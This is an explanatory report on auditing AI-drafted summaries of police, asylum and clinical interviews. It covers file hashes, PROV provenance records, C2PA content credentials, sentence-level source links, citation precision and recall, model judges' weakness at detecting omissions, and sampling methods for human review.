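### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from the full contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page summary or a 40-minute interview. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If a police force calculates the hash of a recording on Tuesday and gets the same hash at trial, the file hasn't changed.

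Someone who altered the recording could also replace its hash, so the police force can sign the hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. A timestamp from a trusted outside service shows that the file existed by a certain time.

Suppose the woman on the doorstep says, "My sister told me she saw him leave," and the AI summary reads, "She saw him leave." The police force can hash and sign both files, and both signatures will pass every check, but the summary will still be wrong. A hash also can't show what happened before the program calculated it, such as the officer switching the camera on late.

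Hashes are also stricter than most people need. Converting the recording to a smaller audio format changes the hash even if nobody can hear the difference, so the police force has to keep the original file or a reliable record of how it made the copy.

### A record for one sentence

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets out a general format for such histories. The documentation for prov, a Python library that implements the format, quotes its three basic definitions. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a sentence. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, as transcription does. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions. The format also has standard connections between them, such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from".

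Here is an invented record for one sentence of a police report.

| Item | Type | Details | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Entity | Body-camera file, its hash, Tuesday 22:41 | |
| Passage | Entity | 14:07 to 14:11 | Derived from the recording |
| Speaker | Agent | The woman, repeating what her sister told her | Responsible for the words in the passage |
| Transcript, version 2 | Entity | Line 212: "My sister told me she saw him leave" | Derived from the recording; corrects version 1, which had "My sitter" |
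| Drafting | Activity | Name and version of the model, full prompt, Tuesday 23:30 | Used transcript version 2 |
| Draft sentence | Entity | "Her sister saw him leave." | Generated by the drafting |
| Editing | Activity | Officer 482, Wednesday 09:12 | Used the draft sentence and the passage |
| Final sentence | Entity | "She said her sister told her that she saw him leave." | Generated by the editing |

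A lawyer with this record can see that the model left out how the woman knew, and that the officer put it back. If the final sentence were wrong, the lawyer could find the step that introduced the error. Draft One's log shows only who used the program and on which recordings.

The sister appears in the "Speaker" row only because somebody chose to include her. PROV tracks files and the steps between them, so a record that named only the woman would be equally valid. An agency that wants to preserve the fact that a statement is hearsay would have to add its own field for how the speaker knew.

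According to the prov documentation, a PROV record is somebody's account of what happened rather than an absolute truth, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid. An officer who never played the passage could still record having used it. Records are more trustworthy if the software fills them in as each step happens, but even an automatic playback log can only show that the audio ran, not that the officer was listening.

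### Content credentials and pasted text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for attaching a file's history to the file itself. Its *content credentials* contain statements about the file (such as "created" or "edited"), a hash that ties them to the content, and a digital signature. The credential is usually stored inside the file, so the software skips that part when it calculates the hash (C2PA, 2026). A credential can also list earlier versions and other inputs, including the prompt for a language model (C2PA, 2025). A police report could therefore come with a signed list of the recording, transcript and prompt used to produce it.

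C2PA states that credentials don't show whether the history recorded in them is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), adds that a reader's trust in the content should depend on how far they trust the signer. It also concludes that conventional offline cameras can't provide high-confidence credentials without secure hardware. A body camera that signs its footage in the street would need such hardware. Security researchers dispute whether the C2PA specifications meet their stated goals, and advise against relying on them for legal evidence yet.

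Plain text is a particular problem because it has no separate place to store a credential. AI-written notes often become plain text when a social worker or officer pastes them into a case management system. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes C2PA's solution, which is to hide the credential among the words. Unicode, the standard for digital text, has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally change how the preceding character looks. There is one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write the whole credential as a run of these characters, which stay with the text when somebody copies it.

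Constable and Hadley, writing for Unicode's technical committee, object that this breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. They suspect that a solution seemed urgent because the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks to generated text. C2PA recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements it.

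The hash covers all the visible text, so the method can protect a complete report pasted unchanged. If an officer copies only the sentence about the sister, the credential either stays behind or no longer matches. Correcting a typing error also breaks the match until somebody signs the text again. Retyping the text removes the credential, and so would a case management system that strips out unusual characters. A language model that summarises the report produces new text with no credential unless the software adds one.

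C2PA guidance also allows agencies to keep credentials in a separate repository. This seems more practical for a police force, because its records system could hold the full history while the pasted text carries only a reference number.

### Links from a sentence to the speaker

A *source link* points from a sentence to the passage it is based on. Unlike a signed history of the file, it helps a reader find the four seconds in which the woman mentions her sister. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no such links in the pilot.

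The safest way to quote a witness is probably to have the model return only a line number and let ordinary software copy that line from the transcript. The model might choose the wrong line, but it can't reword it. Alternatively, the model can copy the words itself, and software can check that they match the transcript. The note-writing prompt in *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in long clinical recordings, requires the model to give an identifier and an exact quotation for every item, and to preserve negation, uncertainty and the speakers' roles.

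Most sentences in a report aren't quotations, so they need citations to transcript lines. *TracSum* (2025) links summaries of medical articles to individual source sentences. It builds on an earlier idea called "traceable text", which lets readers inspect the source of each part of a summary.

The model can add the links as it writes, or software can add them afterwards by finding the most similar passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that the most similar passage isn't necessarily the most faithful evidence. "She saw him leave" closely resembles "My sister told me she saw him leave", so the link would look convincing even if "she" in the report meant the woman speaking rather than her sister. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) instead traces summaries of medical conversations to their source sentences using the model's attention,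 the internal weights that control how much each part of the input affects the next word.

If every transcript line has a timestamp, a link can also play the recording from that second. Only a link to the recording can expose a mistake in the transcript, such as a missing "not". The clip should start early enough to include the officer's question, because a "yes" means little without it.

Software could use the links to find possible omissions by listing the transcript passages that no sentence cites. Most of these passages would be greetings and repetition, so a reviewer would still have to pick out any that mattered.

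### How often the links hold

*MedCite* (2025), which covers medical question answering, uses two standard measures of citation quality. Applied to a report with source links, they are:

citation recall = sentences that their links fully support / all sentences that need a source

citation precision = links that support their sentence / all links

If a report has ten factual sentences and its links fully support seven of them, recall is 70%. If nine of its twelve links support the sentence they are attached to, precision is 75%. The sentence "She heard a bang, and her sister saw him leave" does not count towards recall if its only link is to a source for the bang.

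A tool can score 100% on both measures by linking every sentence of a faithful summary to the whole transcript, but the reader is no better off than without links. An agency comparing tools should therefore also check how long the cited passages are.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested short, exact quotations. They gave 222 invented clinical questions to 14 models, along with relevant sections of four medical guidelines, and asked for a verbatim quotation after every claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model judged whether each quotation fully supported its claim. The judge then looked for evidence the models could have quoted from the material they had read. The table gives results for six of the models.

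| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Including evidence the model could have quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

Most models could quote accurately, but their claims often contained details that weren't in the quotation. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be advised about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks. The quotation supported the advice about aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks. A busy reader might see a genuine quotation about aspirin and assume it covered the timing too.

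The last column suggests that the models hadn't invented most of these details. The evidence was usually in the guidelines, but the model hadn't quoted enough of it. When a link to a witness statement is incomplete, it would therefore often be better to find a second passage than to delete the sentence. Long sentences explain part of the difference between models, but Claude Opus 5 scored below GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Explicitly asking for quotations that support every point improved most models' results but didn't close the gap.

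Two of the researchers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and largely agreed with them. But guidelines are much tidier than interviews. If an officer asks, "Did you see him leave?" and the woman answers, "No, my sister did," a link to the answer alone doesn't show that she meant her sister saw him leave.

Links to whole web pages also often fail to support the statements they're attached to. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources didn't fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. The paper also describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the statement's real source. A citation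 is therefore not evidence that the model used the passage.

### When somebody summarises the summary

Suppose the first summary links "Her sister told her she saw him leave" to line 212 of the transcript. A second model then writes a case briefing from that summary alone. It may drop the link, attach it to a sentence that line 212 doesn't support, or cite the first summary as if it were the witness's own testimony.

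In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such failures through three "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, pass notes to each other and write a report with citations. They sorted each agent's mistakes into four types, which would look like this in the case briefing.

| Mistake | Example in the briefing |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | It adds a bag that the summary doesn't mention |
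| Relying on uncited input | It repeats a sentence that had no link in the summary |
| Uncited output | It repeats the sentence about the sister without its link |
| Insufficient citations | It combines the bang and the sister's account but keeps only the link for the bang |

On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited another agent's internal notes instead of a source. AI-Q's final agent introduced 85% of the errors in its reports, and most of these were faulty citations. Most of the errors from TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, were invented facts.

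Lost links to sources can be difficult to restore. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that lost citations as it repeatedly added findings to summaries of a large collection of documents. Its developers sent the missing citations back to a language model and told it to insert them, but this didn't work at first.

One way to prevent the loss is to keep a record of each statement's provenance and pass it on with the statement. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed short claims through five-step chains of models with four to eight billion parameters. Each model had to write a concise summary for the next. In some chains the models received only the text. In others they also received the claim's source, evidence and history, and a record of whether the evidence supported it. The table gives the results after the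 fifth step.

| Chain | Same meaning, text only | Same meaning, with the record |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout | 63% | 97% |
| Five different models | 31% | 96% |

The improvement is very large, but the record may not be the only cause. Models with the record had to fill in a form with a field for the claim, which may have encouraged them to copy it. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of their method separately. Copying also works well for a single sentence, but somebody summarising a 50-page interview has to leave most of it out.

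The models didn't always preserve the record. At the fourth step of the mixed chain, Mistral returned it complete only 65% of the time. The next model's rate was 99.9%, but each rate compares a model's output only with the record it received, so these rates don't measure how many records stayed complete through the whole chain. A police force could avoid such losses by having ordinary software carry the record and the model write only the sentence.

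The other remedy is to go back to the source. Hirsch and colleagues found that AI-Q's notes, which combined several documents, contained mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences, compared with 4% of the extracts from single documents. On a larger set of 50 questions, giving the final agent the extracts instead of the notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The gain in recall is slightly larger than the standard error of either figure, so it is weak evidence by itself. Telling the agent not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount.

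*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) combines the two approaches. A model summarises each part of a long document and cites the passages it used. The next model receives both the summaries and the cited passages. But the program chooses passages mainly by how often the summaries cite them. If the sister comes up only once in a long interview, her passage might be left out, even if she is the only eyewitness.

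### Storage, privacy and deletion

Audio needs much less storage than video. At 64 kilobits per second, which is ample for speech, a 40-minute interview takes up about 19 megabytes. Video at 4 megabits per second takes up 1.2 gigabytes, over 60 times as much. An agency that can't afford to keep all its video could keep the audio for longer, although it would lose gestures and facial expressions.

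Privacy is a harder problem, because a recording can reveal much more than the statement made from it. A woman reporting abuse may be recognisable by her voice, and her children may be audible in the background. If the report links to the recording, everyone who receives the report might be able to hear it. Agencies can limit this by showing the link to every reader but letting only some play the audio. They could also share only the seconds of audio that the report cites, but a short clip can mislead. When Hirsch and colleagues checked extracts from single documents in two systems, 4–6% of the extracts had lost necessary context.

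Bleeping out an address changes the recording's hash, so the agency has to treat the edited version as a new file derived from the original. Text with hidden credentials could contain a prompt with somebody's name or medical history that the person pasting it can't see.

Data protection law in Britain and the EU generally requires organisations to delete personal data when they no longer need it. The need to check a decision justifies keeping a recording while somebody can still challenge that decision, but not forever. The people involved may also differ on how long they want records kept. An asylum claimant may need the recording for an appeal, while a victim of abuse may want it deleted as soon as the trial ends. Adults who grew up in care may ask for their records decades later, long after any appeal deadline.

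Once every copy of the recording is gone, there is nothing to check its hash against and links to it no longer work. The record can still show which model wrote a sentence and who edited it, but not what the woman said. An agency should therefore set the deletion date for the recording and the documents that rely on it together, and note in the record when it deletes the audio.

A detailed record also creates work in court. Prosecutors may have to review every transcript version, prompt and draft to decide what they must disclose, and a defence lawyer could question an officer for hours about trivial edits. The concern of Axon's product manager about "disclosure headaches" was reasonable. But organising the record by sentence would reduce the work for both sides, because a lawyer who disputes the sentence about the sister would need only the eight entries behind it.

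## Measuring and auditing drift

A provenance record can show which step changed a sentence, but only after somebody suspects the sentence is wrong. An agency that produces thousands of documents a month also needs to know which sentences to check and how common errors are. Software can compare every document with its transcript, while people check a sample against the recordings.

### Checking claims in both directions

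To compare a document with the transcript automatically, a program first splits the document into single claims. For each claim, it finds the most relevant passages of the transcript and uses an entailment check to label the claim as supported, contradicted or absent.

Suppose a woman tells an officer, "I didn't see him, but I heard a door bang about ten, I think, and my sister told me she saw him leave." The report reads, "The witness saw him leave at 10 p.m." This sentence contains two claims, that the witness saw him leave and that he left at 10 p.m.

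| Claim in the report | Closest words in the transcript | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The witness saw him leave | "I didn't see him" | Contradicted |
| He left at 10 p.m. | "I heard a door bang about ten, I think" | Absent |

"Absent" means only that the woman didn't say in this interview that he left at ten. He may well have left then, and the officer might have got the time from a neighbour, so the label is a reason to ask where the time came from, not proof that it was invented.

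The program's labels depend on which passages it finds. As with source links, the most similar passage can mislead. Given only "my sister told me she saw him leave", the program may label the first claim as supported. Including the surrounding lines helps, but in a long interview a speaker may correct herself forty pages later.

To find omissions, the program lists the facts in the transcript and searches the report for each one. Here it would find that the bang and the conversation with the sister are missing.

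Narrower checks can catch changes that an entailment check lets through.

| Check | Transcript | Report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw it | The sister | The witness | Fail |
| Hedges | "about", "I think" | None | Fail |
| Negation | "didn't see" | "saw" | Fail |
| Numbers | Ten | 10 | Pass |
| Dates | None | None | Nothing to check |

The number check passes even though "ten" has changed from the time of the bang to the time he left. A better version would also compare what each number describes. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has a checklist for conversation summaries with similar checks, including whether the summary presents a conclusion as shared when only one person expressed it and whether it merges separate people or events.

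None of these checks can catch a mistake in the transcript. Checking the summaries is also a poor way to detect bad transcripts. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that meeting summaries scored about the same across systems whose transcripts differed in accuracy. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which used conversations in African-accented English, did find that summaries of machine transcripts typically scored 2 to 5 points lower than summaries of human transcripts, but BERTScore, a similarity score, showed no significant difference.

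Somebody therefore has to listen to some of the audio. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes running several speech recognisers on the same recording and using their disagreements to decide what a person should check. This should save a lot of listening, though it will miss any mistake that all the recognisers make.

### Why software misses omissions

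Many organisations check AI text with a *model judge*, a second language model that reads the source and the document and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except that one had a single planted error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

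Eight versions of the judge scored the faulty note below the correct version in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, counting a tie as half. For omissions the figure was 50–63%, where guessing would give 50%. A real auditor has no correct version to compare against, and when the judge scored notes singly, none of its eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than correct notes.

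The model acting as judge probably misses most omissions because a missing sentence leaves it nothing to look up. Better instructions helped only a little. The judge prompt that Fox and colleagues use in their own evaluation work included a line stating that omissions were not errors, and deleting it did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share it caught from 13% to 26%, but it also flagged 12% of the correct notes.

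The researchers got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. They did this in two ways:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose an agency uses the long prompt on 1,000 documents, of which 150 have a serious omission. The prompt would catch about 55 of them, miss 95 and wrongly flag 53 sound documents. That is useful for choosing what to read first, but a document that passes could easily have something missing. Neither method worked when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, though such omissions are arguably less serious because a careful reader could still find the fact. The agency would also have to set its own threshold for flagging documents,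 because the thresholds from the experiment didn't work on notes from commercial products.

The program also needs a way to identify which missing facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written grading guide, agreement between two models rose to 0.66. A police force could write its own guide, in which "I didn't see him" counts as critical and the colour of the front door usually doesn't.

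Alternatively, software can learn from old documents what a summary should include. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The program predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included and flags any that the AI summary leaves out. Checking a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13. At that price, checking 70,000 asylum summaries, the campaigners' estimate for four months, would cost $2,100 to $9,100.

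Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not checking, but a checker trained this way would also learn the old writers' habits. English officers in 2001 left out remarks like "I didn't actually see any damage". A checker trained on the statements they wrote might learn to treat such remarks as unimportant.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a test of whether a summary depends on a particular fact in its source. The program changes that fact, for example from "my sister told me" to "my neighbour told me", and measures whether a language model assigns the same summary a lower probability. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on the fact. The test works much less well after rewording that preserves the meaning, which is a serious limitation here because drafting software rewords almost everything.

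### Agreement between checkers and people

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test on long conversations. The researchers had 28 models summarise each of 1,800 English conversations, some tens of thousands of words long. Graduate students labelled claims and key facts for 120 of the summaries, and the researchers compared seven model checkers with the students.

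The checkers were very good at deciding whether a summary contained a given key fact, with scores of 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1. These checkers received a list of key facts that another model and human experts had already prepared, so their scores don't contradict the results on omissions. They did worse at deciding whether the conversation supported a claim. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of supported claims they passed and the share of unsupported claims they flagged) ranged from 75% to 87%.

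A checker with 87% accuracy still produces many false alarms when most claims are supported. GPT-5's summaries in the same study were about 96% faithful. In 1,000 claims at that rate, a checker that was right 87% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims would flag 35 of the 40 unsupported claims and 125 of the 960 supported ones. Nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong, and a reviewer who keeps finding no error may stop looking carefully.

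The type of error matters too. Ramnath and colleagues, whose annotators found speaker mix-ups in AI summaries, also measured how well two models detected other errors that could change testimony.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A whole turn of the conversation is missing | 83% | 60% |
| Something a speaker said appears as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Separate details are wrongly joined | 69% | 54% |

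These are balanced accuracies, so 50% is again no better than guessing. Newer models may well do better, but an agency should test its checker on each type of error separately, because a single quality score can hide the differences. In an earlier round of the contest described in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), GPT-4 rated meeting minutes on adequacy, fluency, grammar and relevance, and all four ratings rose and fell together, so well-written minutes could get a good mark for content as well.

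Results from hospital records look better. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, reports that one model's ratings of record summaries agreed strongly with clinicians' ratings. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. But written records are tidier than interviews, and agreeing on a summary's overall quality is easier than noticing that it no longer mentions the sister.

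Human labels are also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's judgements of whether a whole summary is faithful often don't hold for its individual sentences. When an annotator labelled 492 sentences one at a time, the best model judge's labels differed from the annotator's on 10–14% of them, and the worst's on up to 29%. Some of those differences may have been due to the annotator's mistakes.

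How strict a checker is can matter more than which checker an agency uses. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers examine possible errors in clinical notes. The same model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to be strict about what counts as an error and 79.0% when told to be lenient. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one round of changes to the checklist cut the share of sound summaries that passed from 78% to 55%.

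A published fault rate therefore means little without the reviewers' instructions. An agency that changes those instructions should re-mark some old documents under the new instructions, to tell whether a higher fault rate comes from a worse tool or stricter marking.

### How many documents to check

People still need to read a random sample, both to find errors that the software misses and to measure how good the software is. The number they need depends on how common the faults are and how many of them reviewers notice. If p is the share of documents with a fault, c is the share of those that a reviewer catches, and n is the number of documents in the sample, then

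chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pc), rounded up

| Documents with a fault | Sample if reviewers catch every fault | Sample if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 13 | 26 |
| 9% | 32 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages missed two thirds of the planted errors, so reviewers who catch half the faults would be doing better than they did. An agency can estimate the share its own reviewers catch by slipping a few documents with known faults into the sample.

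If very good reviewers find no faults in 32 documents, a fault rate of 9% or more is unlikely, but a lower rate could still be unsafe. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample. The Home Office's experts failed 45 of 203 asylum summaries at first review. If those summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%.

Campaigners object that 203 summaries were only about 0.3% of the total. That share matters little, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many documents it contains. But a sample of 203 is too small to support firm conclusions about individual groups of claimants.

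### Splitting the sample

Suppose an agency conducts 90% of its interviews in English and the other 10% through an interpreter. If 2% of the English interviews and 30% of the interpreted ones produce a faulty summary, the overall rate is 4.8%. That rate seems tolerable, but it doesn't describe either group.

An ordinary random sample can easily miss faults in the summaries for a small group of claimants. If 5% of claimants speak a particular language, a sample of 203 would include about ten of them. Even if 9% of the summaries in that language were faulty, there would be a 39% chance that all ten were sound. The agency should draw a large enough sample from each group, which means at least 32 summaries to detect a fault rate of 9%. It should then weight the results to get an overall figure.

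Transcription and translation errors vary so much by language and accent that both are obvious ways to divide the sample. Case type also matters because some accounts are harder to summarise. A summary may lose more of a claimant's account if it hints at sexual violence than if it lists dates of arrest. However, agencies seldom record a speaker's accent, and labelling people by accent raises privacy problems. Reviewers could note the accent when they listen and keep the label out of the case file.

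In its pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. It recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout, including for differences between types of case.

Reviewers will find more faults per hour in a sample that concentrates on suspicious documents than in a random one, but the fault rate in that sample can't be applied to all documents. An agency that wants both to find faults and to estimate how common they are should keep the two samples separate.

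### Auditing summaries and auditing decisions

The quality of decisions is a poor measure of the quality of summaries, and the reverse is also true. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript may reach the right decision despite a bad summary, while another may read a perfect summary and still get the law wrong.

An omission is especially hard to find by reviewing decisions. If a summary leaves out an arrest and the caseworker never learns of it, the refusal letter won't mention it either. The letter may look well reasoned to a reviewer who doesn't go back to the interview. Illingworth points out that the Home Office's only mandatory quality check excludes the summary.

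In an outside audit of the quality of asylum decisions, inspectors working for Tuckett, the borders inspector, examined 102 cases (48 refusals, 33 grants and 21 withdrawals), interviewed staff and visited decision-making units. All the cases predated the general release of the summarising tool. A similar inspection could cover the summaries too if inspectors compared each one with its transcript. A random sample of 102 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty summary if about 3% of all summaries were faulty.

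### Test recordings and repeated runs

Instead of relying on real cases, auditors can write a script, have actors record it and put the recording through the whole system. They know exactly what the actors said, so nobody has to argue about unclear passages. A police script might include a witness who corrects a time, repeats something her sister told her and says "no" while the officer is still talking, with a television on in the background.

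For *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues put the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial products. Most came from existing research collections, but the researchers wrote 40 themselves and, in 30 of these, planted details that such tools tend to get wrong. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31% contained at least one confirmed failure. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one consultation the doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed this to a wrist brace, much as witnesses correct themselves, but some notes recorded that the patient had received the splint.

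Scripts may make a tool look better than it is. Only 18% of the notes from the consultations with planted details had a confirmed failure, compared with 43% of those from the British recordings, in which real clinicians spoke to actors. The auditor should keep the script secret and run the test personally, rather than leave it to the supplier as Ontario did.

The test needs repeating after every update, which is difficult if nobody announces updates. None of the three products gave the researchers a version number, so they could only record the dates they made the notes.

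Running the same recording through the system several times shows which sentences are unstable. If the sister appears in seven summaries out of ten, a caseworker has a 30% chance of getting one without her. Ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run in ten. But a model that leaves her out every time will look stable, so this test can't replace a comparison with the recording. Outsiders can attempt repeated runs too. Illingworth reconstructed the Home Office's unpublished prompt and ran it a hundred times, although nobody outside the department can tell how closely it matches the real one.

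### Comparing AI with human notes

To decide whether to go back to human-written documents, an agency needs to compare their fault rate with that of AI documents marked in the same way. Published comparisons disagree. *One note in three* cites one by Reddy and colleagues, in which eleven AI products scored below human note-takers on every aspect of quality. It also cites a supplier's own study, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. In *Afrispeech-Dialog*, by contrast, experts ranked the leading models' summaries above those written by other experts.

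Unreliable ratings may explain some of this. When two people rated the same 220 emergency department notes on the PDQI-9 questionnaire, their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

Auditors also can't assume a human-written note is accurate. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections against their transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some also left out the doctor's uncertainty. One recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

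A fairer test would check both handwritten and software-drafted statements against recordings. A police force could record a random set of interviews, have officers write statements by hand for half of them and use the software for the other half. Reviewers who didn't know how each statement was produced could then count the errors.

### Who can audit

Different auditors can answer different questions, and they need different access.

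| Auditor | What it can find out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | How often each kind of fault occurs, and at which step | Recordings, transcripts, first drafts, final texts, prompts and model versions |
| A regulator or inspector | Whether some agencies, products or groups of people fare worse | The power to choose its own sample and run its own test recordings |
| A court | Whether one disputed document is faithful | The recording, the first draft and, if necessary, an expert |
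| The defence, or a claimant's lawyer | What changed in the client's case | The same material as the court, early enough to use it, and the agency's audit results |

The agency has the best access, but it is checking its own work. Hospitals have the same problem. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes, and it points out that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary. Outsiders who have the recordings and the finished documents can still measure errors without seeing how the model works, but they need more access to trace an error's cause.

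A defence lawyer can compare one client's statement with the recording in detail, but can't tell from one case that the tool often turns hearsay into eyewitness evidence. An error rate from the agency's audit would give the lawyer a reason to check the client's document, but wouldn't show whether that document was wrong.

### Duties to monitor

As of late 2026, the rules that apply to these tools deal much more with disclosure and record-keeping than with measuring errors. California's law on AI-drafted police reports preserves records that make an audit possible, but neither that law nor Utah's requires anyone to carry one out.

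Bot Mutiny reports that Britain's Home Office has told journalists it regularly monitors its asylum tools. Under the government's AI Playbook, departments should have "the right assurance in place". The legal opinion for the Open Rights Group tested the tools against this principle and criticised the Home Office's lack of transparency about how it assures and benchmarks them. According to the Open Rights Group, the opinion concluded that the failure to follow the Playbook and comply with wider legal obligations was likely to be unlawful. Public bodies also have an equality duty, which is a good reason to measure errors by group, but neither the duty nor the Playbook sets a maximum error rate.

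Government departments must list their algorithmic tools on a public register. Illingworth found that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had registered their summarising tools, but the Home Office hadn't registered either of its asylum tools. The Home Office replied that it had begun developing them before registration became mandatory and was completing the records retrospectively.

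The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". But its own evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages, when an audit could still prevent most of the harm. The borders inspector could examine the tools without a commission from the department, and the inspector's reports go to Parliament by law. But the inspector can only recommend changes. In 2021 the inspector called for a published service standard for asylum decisions, and Tuckett found that recommendation still open nearly five years later.
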